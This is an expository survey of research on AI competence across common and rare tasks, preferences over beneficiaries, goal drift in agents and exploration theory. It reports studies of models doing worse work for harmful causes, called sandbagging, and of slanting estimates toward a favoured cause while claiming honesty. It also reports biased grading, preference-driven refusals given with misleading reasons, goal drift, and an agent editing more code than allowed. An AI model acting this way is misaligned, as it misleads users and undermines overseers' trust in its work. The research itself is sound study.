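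On a rare task, the model has had little practice at estimating how well an answer fits the input, so the general likelihood of the answer's text matters more. The errors support this explanation. When GPT-4 tried to decode a message about a university professor who had founded a newspaper, encoded with a shift of 10, it answered with the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

Even when the instruction stays the same, success also depends on how probable the correct answer is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words. The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded text in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

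McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models calculate the two factors separately. In the 2024 version, they also note that any system that learns from statistics would probably do better at common tasks. The performance gaps between common and rare tasks are therefore evidence that practice matters, but they don't show that only training on text prediction would produce them.

### What reasoning models change

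Telling GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy in base 9 but lowered it in base 8. The same instruction helped substantially with shift ciphers, but GPT-4 still did better with common shifts and likely answers.

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 on five of the task pairs. On the original examples, it did about equally well on common and rare versions. For acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

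A difference could be hard to see in scores this close to 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort lists of words that all began with "i", which forced it to compare later letters, and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also gave it coded messages with less likely answers, and it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, although it had done about equally well on both when the answers were likely.

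OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it contained. For both ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. For Pig Latin, the formulas and sorting, it used about the same number on both versions. A user would have got correct answers to many rare requests, but some would have taken more computation.

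The preference for likely answers was more persistent. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because the model favours likely text while writing out its reasoning, or because it favours lines of reasoning that lead to a plausible answer.

DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, showed behaviour that would fit the second explanation. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), it decoded a shift cipher correctly but needed a long chain of reasoning, repeatedly questioning its answer because the decoded text made no sense in English. When encoding text with a shift of 3, it got the intermediate steps right but the final answer wrong. The rarity of the instruction can't explain that mistake, since 3 is one of the most common shifts.

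*CipherBank* (2025) reports that the models it tested, including DeepSeek-R1, often got names wrong when decoding two relatively complicated ciphers. Names are hard to guess from the surrounding words, so these errors may be another effect of the models favouring likely text. But the ciphers differ in difficulty, so the results can't isolate the effect of rarity.

The tests of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 show that reasoning can remove most of the errors on easy rare tasks, but they don't measure the error rates of current models. They also don't show whether a model that scores equally well on the common and rare versions of a task would still do so on longer or less predictable problems.

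### People and unfamiliar rules

People probably find base 9 harder than base 10 too, so a gap in accuracy may not be unusual. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they expect that people with limited time would do worse under unfamiliar rules, and that many could reach the right answer given enough time to think and check their work. The models arguably had too little opportunity to do the same, although GPT-4 was still about 12 points less accurate in base 9 than in base 10 when given 16 worked examples.

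McCoy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did better on a task they had practised than on a similar new one. They suspect that people are less sensitive than language models to how common a task is, because people can keep a rule in mind and apply it deliberately. But they acknowledge that a firm conclusion would require testing people and models under the same conditions.

The matched pairs therefore don't show that uneven competence is unique to language models. If unfamiliar rules mainly make people slower rather than less accurate, o1's results on the easier ciphers and acronyms are similar. It was about as accurate on the rare version as on the common one but took more steps.

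### Handing the procedure to a program

A model that can run code doesn't have to decode each letter itself. If A is 0 and Z is 25, a short program can calculate

decoded letter = (coded letter − k) mod 26,

where k is the shift and "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The program works equally well for any k, because its procedure doesn't depend on how often anyone has used that shift. The model only has to recognise the task, write the program and supply the right number. McCoy and colleagues report informally that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks.

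This makes the combined system more even across goals, but it doesn't show that the language model alone has become more even. It also relies on the model writing the program well. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on unfamiliar programming languages. They must solve 80 short problems in five obscure languages, though they can solve the same problems in Python with 100% accuracy. The best result among five leading models was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, in Befunge-98.

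The difference is much larger than o1's gaps on the original task pairs, but here the rare version is also harder. Brainfuck, another of the languages, has only eight commands and no named variables, so a program that takes a few lines in Python may need a long series of small steps. The benchmark's scores therefore combine the effects of rarity and added difficulty without separating them.

Agents may be able to avoid some of that extra work. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) studies four of the same languages. Metaprogramming means writing programs that produce or modify other programs. For instance, an agent could write a Python program that generates the Brainfuck code, and so work mostly in a language it knows well. If it can also run the result and correct its mistakes, its success on a rare request depends on its tools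 as well as on the model's training.

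## Language models working for causes they favour or disfavour

Common and rare versions of a task, such as sums in base 10 and base 9, never match perfectly in difficulty. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only who benefits. For example, a model can write an essay on the same topic twice, once to win money for a cause it ranks highly and once for a cause it ranks low. If its essays for the low-ranked cause are reliably worse, lack of skill can't be the reason, because both versions require the same skill.

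A language model may fail to help a cause because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because it deliberately does worse work without saying so. After an open refusal, the user can look for help elsewhere. Deliberately poor work is harder to detect, since one bad result could have many causes. Researchers therefore have to count refusals separately and compare the model's work across many attempts for different beneficiaries.

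### Measuring preferences from paired choices

To run such a comparison, researchers first need to know which causes a model favours. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two outcomes at a time to language models and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. The choices mostly fitted a consistent ranking, so a model that chose A over B and B over C usually chose A over C as well. More capable models were more consistent. "Preference" here means a stable pattern of choices and doesn't imply that a model has feelings.

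The usual way to turn such choices into numbers goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome i has a *utility* uᵢ, and its appeal varies randomly around uᵢ from one choice to the next, with a spread of σᵢ. The probability of choosing i over j is then

P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If both spreads are 1, two outcomes with equal utility each win half the time. A gap of 1 raises the better outcome's share to about 76%, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 92%. A computer searches for the utilities that best fit the observed choices, and researchers check them against choices they held back.

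Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted such utilities for seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 89% for every model and type of outcome. Many of the rankings were unsurprising, with the models preferring saving more lives to saving fewer, and elephants to cockroaches. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, reports that the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

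Developers presumably didn't intend these rankings. If the rankings also affected how well a model works, two users making the same request could get better or worse help depending on who the work was for.

### The same writing task for a different prize

Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and analyses of technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's text won. The outcome was either a political policy or saving a number of people of one religion or country, or animals of one species.

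Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the prize. One prize came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the prizes. They compared each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to favour the first text, and the majority decided.

The researchers also ran comparisons in which they changed something else in the prompt. Leaving out ties, the results were:

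| Version tested | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcome | Disfavoured outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Favoured outcome | Help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Explicit call for effort | No call for effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

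The favoured prize won 51.2% of the time, which is too close to the 50% expected if it made no difference to count as an effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for the favoured prize, while the call for effort produced a clear improvement in 25 of them.

### Why the controls matter

A result of 51.2% would mean little by itself, because the judges might have been unable to tell good writing from bad, or the models might already have been writing as well as they could. Both explanations are unlikely, since the call for effort led to texts that the judges clearly preferred. Favoured prizes did no better than the prompt without the call, which offered help for a children's hospital, although there was evidently room for improvement.

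The models might also have ignored the prize entirely, especially as the prompts told them to focus solely on the topic. But in the same kind of competition, they wrote worse when winning would help a harmful cause, so their writing could depend on what winning would lead to.

Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable tendency for the favoured side to win more often as the gap in utility between the two prizes grew. This counts against the possibility that the prizes were too similar in value to affect the writing. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition without a prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result either. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% for favoured outcomes, 59.5% for disfavoured ones and 57.3% with no incentive.

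The study could still have missed a small effect. The interval extends to a win rate of 53.6%, excluding ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. The judges also tended to favour longer texts, and the call for effort made the incident analyses about 66 words longer. The control therefore shows that the judges could detect differences such as length, but they might have missed an occasional factual error.

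A different objection from a reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* was that it's hard to make an essay competition with human lives at stake seem realistic. The reply was that more realistic prompts risk hinting at how the model should behave, and that other researchers can try other scenarios. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost.

### Worse work for harmful causes

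Harmful causes are an exception to the general pattern. Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals before the judging, so the lower win rate comes from texts the models did write. The drop was largest for grant abstracts, where the harmful side won 29.9% of the time. The abstracts for harmful causes were about 20 words shorter and weaker on points such as how to measure the project's impact.

Zhou and Ackerman compare this to *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The models could write better abstracts on the same projects, so they didn't lack the skill. But the judges' verdicts can't show whether a model lowered its quality on purpose or whether the mention of harm disrupted its writing in some other way.

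The researchers chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid supporting, rather than taking them from the models' own rankings. Many of the disfavoured prizes were small benefits, such as saving one cockroach. Models may therefore respond to whether a cause helps or harms, but not to how large the benefit is. This explanation fits the policy prizes less well, because the lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty.

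### Donation advice and test questions

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of behaviour in the same five unnamed models. They ranked 72 possible donation recipients by asking the models which recipient in each pair had the more positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, a user who had won a lottery asked which of two recipients to give the money to.

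The advice followed the rankings almost exactly. Agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. This shows that the models' opinions are stable, but the two questions are very similar. Someone who thinks a charity does the most good would recommend it, but might not be willing to work harder for it.

The next test was closer to the essay competition. The user asked a yes-or-no question about a short passage and promised to donate the prize money to a named recipient if the answer was correct. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they ranked highly. One of them answered 88.9% of questions correctly for the least favoured recipients and 89.5% for the most favoured, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. A third model tended to be more accurate for recipients it ranked low, and the other two showed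 no clear pattern.

On longer tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity challenges, none of the five models did significantly better for its five favourite recipients than for its five least favourite. This part of the study had too few attempts to detect small differences. Slama and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results are little evidence of what a model might do after thinking about the beneficiary.

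They offer two explanations for the weak effects on accuracy. Training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences. If so, the preferences could matter more where that training is weaker. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which are enough to answer a question about charities but don't motivate the model.

### Persistence and slanted estimates

The clearest differences appear in tests where a model's output directly affects who benefits. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked three models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient. The payment tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times each model tried before giving up. They left out refusals and separately asked the models how much they would like each recipient to receive a donation.

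All three models tried harder for some recipients than for others. The correlation between the number of attempts and the model's stated liking for the recipient was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a real payment had a 20% chance of going through on each attempt, an agent would succeed about 49% of the time with three attempts and about 74% with six. Persistence alone can therefore change how often an agent succeeds, even though each attempt requires the same skill.

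Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were most persistent when the user let them choose the recipient. They made more attempts than when the user named the same recipients, so having a choice seems to have increased their effort. GPT-5.5 didn't show this pattern. Betley and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory. More attempts also aren't always better. In one run, Claude stopped after three errors, explained the problem and asked what to do next, which many users would want.

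Another of their tests measured accuracy. The user asked for the most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Swapping the causes changed most models' estimates, even though the correct answer stayed the same.

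In one example, a good cause would benefit only from an estimate of 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times and ended at 36 million, while a summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Qwen models more often said openly that they were aiming to help the good cause. Both behaviours make the answer less reliable, but users are warned of this only when the model states its aim.

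Models also graded answers differently depending on which model was said to have written them. When Betley and colleagues labelled answers from a single model as the work of several different ones, Anthropic's coding agent scored answers higher when they were attributed to an Anthropic model than when they were attributed to an OpenAI model. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent, which could evidently grade evenly all along, but not from OpenAI's.

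These results don't contradict the essay study, because the tasks differ in what a model has to do to help its favoured side. Moving an estimate across a threshold or repeating a payment takes no extra skill, but writing a better essay does, and it helps the cause only if the essay wins. The studies also used different models, so a direct comparison would require giving the same models both kinds of task.

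### Choosing which task to do

A model may also favour certain kinds of work, regardless of who benefits. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had them start on the one they chose. Some pairs contained a short and a long version of the same task. The models were usually more likely to choose the short version when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The difference tended to be larger for more capable models.

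In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer and tended to avoid those whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the study's estimate, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. They almost always preferred questions based on what models write when they are free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure, but it may partly be a preference for style. A language model helped to write those questions, while people wrote the others, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions.

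These experiments measured which tasks the models chose, not how well they did them. An assistant normally has no choice of task, and a model that prefers writing metaphors to sorting lists may still sort a list perfectly. The results are more relevant to agents that decide what to do next, since such an agent could neglect tedious parts of a project even though it is able to do them.

A model's behaviour can be consistent even when a questionnaire fails to predict it. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), models played three games in which a player's own gain can conflict with the group's interests. Preferences estimated from standard questionnaires didn't consistently predict the models' moves, but estimates based on moves in one game helped to predict moves in the others. A weak link between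 a ranking and later behaviour therefore doesn't show that a model lacks stable tendencies, because the ranking may have measured the wrong ones.

How a model treats people can also change with little effect on its general ability. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on documents that differed only in the motives they gave to users of AI assistants. The copies then played a game in which they could send up to $10 to a partner who might return some of it. After seeing ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, the copy trained on documents about exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The copy trained on documents about helpful users sent the person $4.30. Benchmark scores were broadly similar across the copies, so a test of general ability would have revealed little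 of the change.

### Goals a model refuses

Rates of open refusal differed more across causes than any measure of quality did. In the Bitcoin experiment, all three models refused to send money to a charity described as linked to Hamas. GPT-5.5 also refused all 50 requests to pay the Democratic National Committee and 47 of 50 requests to pay the Trump campaign, but only 16 of 50 to pay the Chinese Communist Party. The steps are the same for every recipient, so an inability to make payments does not explain these refusals.

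Betley and colleagues were right to leave out refusals when measuring persistence, but this means the figure for the Trump campaign is based on three runs. A user who wants to make that payment would care more that GPT-5.5 refused 94% of the time. Under the competence test, a model can be equally good at two goals when it agrees to pursue them, yet almost useless for one because it usually refuses. Developers may want this outcome for some goals, such as funding violence.

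Refusals can also follow a model's preferences. When Slama and colleagues asked for donation advice, models sometimes declined to choose, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts when they ranked the recipients low. Pairing two low-ranked recipients led to more refusals than their separate effects would predict.

The reasons that models give don't always reveal this. On the yes-or-no questions, one model refused more often when the prize would go to a recipient it ranked low, and for those recipients it was more likely to object that answering would be cheating. The competition was the same for every recipient, so the objection applied equally to all of them. A user who saw only one refusal could easily mistake a preference about the recipient for a rule about competitions.

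## Agents whose goal is changed in the middle of the work

In most of the tests so far, the system received its goal at the start and kept it until the end. But users often change their minds partway through, like a taxi passenger who is halfway to the station and asks to go to the hospital instead.

Changing the goal partway through a task makes no difference to the simplest goal-conditioned policies. A policy π(a | s, g) responds only to the current state and goal, so a taxi that gets a new destination while on a bridge behaves exactly like one that starts there with that destination. A language model agent also receives a record of the earlier goal and everything it did to pursue it. The earlier work also changes the world. For example, a robot may already be holding the wrong object when it gets the new instruction, and its training may never have included that combination.

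### A robot holding the wrong object

In *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions given to 13 vision-language-action (VLA) model configurations while the robot was carrying out LIBERO tasks. After each change, they discarded any movements the policy had already planned and gave it another 300 steps. The policies succeeded in 95.8% of attempts at the original object-handling tasks, but in only 1.6% when the instruction switched to a different object partway through.

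The timing probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 often fails at new LIBERO tasks even when it has the new instruction from the start. They call this weakness instruction-action binding. In further tests by Jiang and colleagues, policies often completed the original task before the updated one. The robot's physical state also matters. When the researchers used a script to open the gripper and return the arm to its default position before the policy continued, success rose from 2% to 38% for π0.5 and from 8% to 48% for another VLA, DM0.5. The script had no information about where the objects were, and it sometimes moved objects that should have stayed in place.

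A robot can also reach the new goal without responding to the new instruction. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues continued the task twice from the same moment, once with the old instruction and once with the new one, and scored both attempts on the new goal. If the robot reaches the new goal equally often with either instruction, the new instruction made no difference.

### Measuring goal drift

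*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, published in the 2025 proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Each agent managed investments for a fictional firm in a simulated stock market. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context, gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every quarter, the agent received news and a budget, and used tools to buy and sell stocks, each of which suited one goal or the other.

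In the *adversarial pressure* setting, the agent spent 30 quarters receiving news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal, none of which told it to change its goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that low-emission investments were hurting its members.

In the *goal switching* setting, the system prompt told the agent to start with a temporary goal, such as raising profits until the firm managed $5 billion, and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. The temporary phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. The agent had to notice for itself that the temporary phase was over. This setting is easier in one respect than a real change of goal, because the system prompt described both goals from the beginning.

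The main score uses the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks suited to its assigned goal, φ:

drift through actions = φ_baseline − φ_test, or 0 if the result is negative.

Suppose an agent has $50 million to invest during the test and puts $30 million into low-emission stocks, so φ_test is 0.6. In a baseline run, with no pressure and no temporary goal, the same model invests 80% of its budget in such stocks. Its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The model is compared with its own baseline, as agents were compared with specialists earlier. If a model is bad at finding low-emission stocks, both shares will be low, and it won't count as drifting.

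Very small scores may not indicate drift, because Arike and colleagues replaced negative results with 0 before averaging over 20 pairs of runs. An agent that invested five percentage points more than its baseline in half of the runs and five less in the other half would score 0.025, although on average it hadn't drifted.

A second score measures drift through inaction. It is the share of the final portfolio still held in stocks bought for the temporary goal, minus the share held in such stocks after the baseline run. If the share is 40% after the test and 5% after the baseline run, the score is 0.35.

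### Buying the right stocks but keeping the wrong ones

Under pressure, all four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With emissions as the goal, the scores were 0.25 to 0.37. Arike and colleagues can't tell whether the models preferred cutting emissions or the messages in favor of it were more persuasive. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal.

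Even with this stronger prompt, most of the models drifted after a temporary goal, and longer temporary phases increased the drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through actions in any of 240 runs. Its only notable score for drift through inaction was 0.72, after 64 quarters with pressure added.

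An agent that buys the right stocks but keeps its high-emission ones passes the behaviour test, because it has evidently responded to its main goal. But it hasn't finished the job, because the instructions explicitly told agents to sell the high-emission stocks.

### What causes the drift

After a long temporary phase, the agent has a longer context, a more complicated portfolio and more examples of itself pursuing the other goal. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these effects by changing one part of the setup at a time.

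They first replaced the record of the temporary phase with a single repeated token, keeping the length the same. Most drift scores fell substantially, so length alone was not the main cause. They then kept the portfolio but erased the record. Drift no longer increased with the length of the temporary phase, which suggests that the complicated portfolio was not the cause either. The robots, by contrast, performed much better when a script changed only their physical state.

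Arike and colleagues also tested the influence of the agent's own past actions by replacing its earlier replies with meaningless strings, to see whether it would copy whatever pattern it found in its context. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be the most affected. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies nonsense also can't buy or sell anything, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing any other goal.

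### Newer models and inherited histories

The four models are now several generations old. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiments with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used a different score, based on what the agent owns at each moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable stocks − unsuitable stocks) / total budget.

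An agent with 80% of its money in suitable stocks and 20% in unsuitable ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. There is no baseline to subtract, and an agent can return to 0 by correcting its portfolio, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift. They did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the models took over after a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the main goal. Most of the others recognised that goal and invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had.

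Some of this may have been a misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini performed much worse when the prompt didn't specify that the budget included stocks the firm already owned. The effects also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to order a queue of patients, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

Menon and colleagues also tested actually replacing the goal. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote its system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal, without mentioning the change in the conversation. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. The models that failed may not have noticed the new prompt, or they may have given more weight to their own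 past actions.

A model that resists drift may not always obey its system prompt. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and the user immediately asked for lower emissions, the Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than the Gemini models did, but was among the models most prone to drift.

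### Changes during coding and web tasks

Agents from 2026 also have trouble with changes during a task. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved the state of 17 coding agents partway through a task and continued each run twice, once with a change and once without. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system, succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 62% to 18%.

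Only one of the 12 kinds of change was a revised goal. Others included a colleague editing the code and a tool starting to work differently. The changed continuations also had to pass extra checks, such as whether the agent had rechecked the current state before finishing. The drop therefore measures how well agents cope with change in general, not only the effect of the earlier goal.

With five of the systems, Huang and colleagues tried adding a notice of the change, then adding an up-to-date description of the project, and finally removing the conversation from before the change. Removing the old conversation produced the largest gain in four of the five, but the share of cases in which the agents succeeded both with and without the change still reached only 11% to 18%.

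In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied revised requests more directly. Their agents used websites for tasks such as finding a flight, while the user added requirements or changed earlier ones. For 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, they compared giving the requirements in stages with giving the full request at the start. Across five models, giving them in stages improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in 40%.

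Zhang and colleagues then tried several ways of handling revisions with one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| At each revision | Requirements met | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 64.7% | 50.3 |
| Merge all instructions into one | 71.8% | 44.9 |
| Clear the history | 64.8% | 53.6 |
| Clear the history and merge the instructions | 66.3% | 52.8 |
| Clear the history and restart the browser | 58.6% | 59.7 |
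| Clear, restart and merge | 52.5% | 61.5 |

Merging the instructions helped most, probably because the agent no longer had to work out the current goal from several messages. Clearing the history made almost no difference by itself, and restarting the browser threw away useful work. The revisions in *DynaRev* change preferences, such as a price limit, but never the basic aim, so most of the earlier work remains relevant. If the basic aim had changed, the history might have hindered the agent more.

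Instructions also limit how an agent may pursue its goal, and capable agents don't always follow those limits. In one case that Huang and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original tests but edited more of the code than it was allowed to.

### A lost goal or a wrong map

An agent that acts against its goal may have stopped pursuing it or may be pursuing it badly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in individual decisions. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. The model saw the whole maze as text, and a planning program computed which moves lay on a shortest route.

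The share of correct moves fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in those with the most walls. This increase in errors with difficulty suggests limited ability. Rotating the maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model had no detectable bias toward goals in particular places.

In some mazes, the agent had to collect a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Limited ability doesn't easily explain this, because the maze had become easier. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

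To look for mistaken beliefs, they trained a small network, called a *probe*, to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe produced a rough map that usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. Suppose the agent moves left when the goal is on its right. If the map also shows the goal on the right, the move makes no sense even given what the agent seems to believe. If the map shows the goal on the left, the agent may be pursuing the correct goal with wrong information.

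On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were correct on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 88% in mazes with few walls to 37% in those with the most. Many errors therefore seem to come from faulty knowledge of the maze, though the map doesn't explain most of the errors in the densest mazes.

This interpretation depends on the map showing what the model believes. The probe was trained to predict the real maze but got only about 70% of squares right, so some errors in the map may be the probe's own. A wrong map can also make a bad move look sensible by chance. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%). When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the real maze, but allowing more positions also makes any move more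 likely to count as correct.

Another probe was trained to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Before the model had reasoned about its move, the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After the model had reasoned, the probe was better at predicting the next move (66%, up from 42%) but worse at predicting five or more. The activations therefore contain some information about a route, as expected if the agent was planning its way to the goal.

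Arghal and colleagues could not show that the agent uses the information the probes found. In preliminary tests, they overwrote activations to represent the agent or the goal in a different place. Overwriting one layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the agent's choices. The choices changed only when they overwrote every layer at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it gives its move.

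## Theorems and a dispute about the cost of serving any goal

The experiments so far all tested particular systems, so a weakness at one goal could come from the network, the training data or the wording of the request. Theorems can address more generally how much an agent must learn about the world to be ready for one goal, a list of goals, or every possible goal. The answers bear on a dispute about whether an agent that can serve any goal would require too many resources to be realistic.

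### The price of exploring

A hypothetical robot explores an unfamiliar building with S states, A actions in each state and H steps in each episode. It receives no reward while exploring, but records what its actions do. A user then supplies a reward function that gives a reward between 0 and 1 on each step, and the robot must work out a policy from its records, without exploring further. The policy is good enough if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible total. Exploration is measured by the number of episodes it takes.

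Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much exploration would prepare an agent for every reward function at once. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much would prepare it for a list of N tasks. Earlier researchers had already settled the case of a single known reward function. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the results are:

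| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that every method needs |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward function | SAH²/ε² | SAH²/ε² |
| N tasks | log N · SAH⁵/ε² | log N · SAH²/ε² |
| Every reward function | S²AH⁵/ε² | S²AH²/ε² |

In a building with 1,000 states, preparing for every reward function takes about 1,000 times as many episodes as learning one known reward function, if we ignore constants and powers of H. Preparing for 50 tasks takes about 4 times as many episodes as learning one, since the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9, while learning the 50 tasks separately would take 50 times as many.

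Even the factor of 4 is too high, because the full formula contains log N + ι. The term ι is another logarithm, which grows with S, A, H and the number of episodes and is present even for a single task. With 1,000 states, four actions and 100 steps, ι is at least 12.9, so going from one task to 50 raises the bound by less than a third.

Later work lowered the exponents on H. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) showed that about S²AH³/ε² episodes are enough for every reward function, which matches the best earlier method. For a fixed list of reward functions, about SAH³/ε² are enough, as long as the list is no longer than some fixed power of S, A and H. The paper allows an action's effects to differ from step to step, and in that setting no method can improve on this second bound, even for one reward function known in advance.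 When ε is small, an agent can therefore prepare for a long list of goals with almost as few episodes as it needs for one.

The amount of exploration needed also depends on the format of the goals. If each goal is to reach a particular state at a particular step, the robot's list has S × H entries. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, the list has 100,000 goals, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 11.5. By this measure, an agent that accepts any target state needs far less exploration than one that accepts any reward function.

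### Why every reward costs more than many rewards

Suppose one action leads to any of 1,000 rooms with equal probability. The robot tries it a million times and estimates each room's probability by counting. If a user has already decided that 500 particular rooms earn a reward, the robot only needs the total probability of those rooms. Some counts are too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 0.0005.

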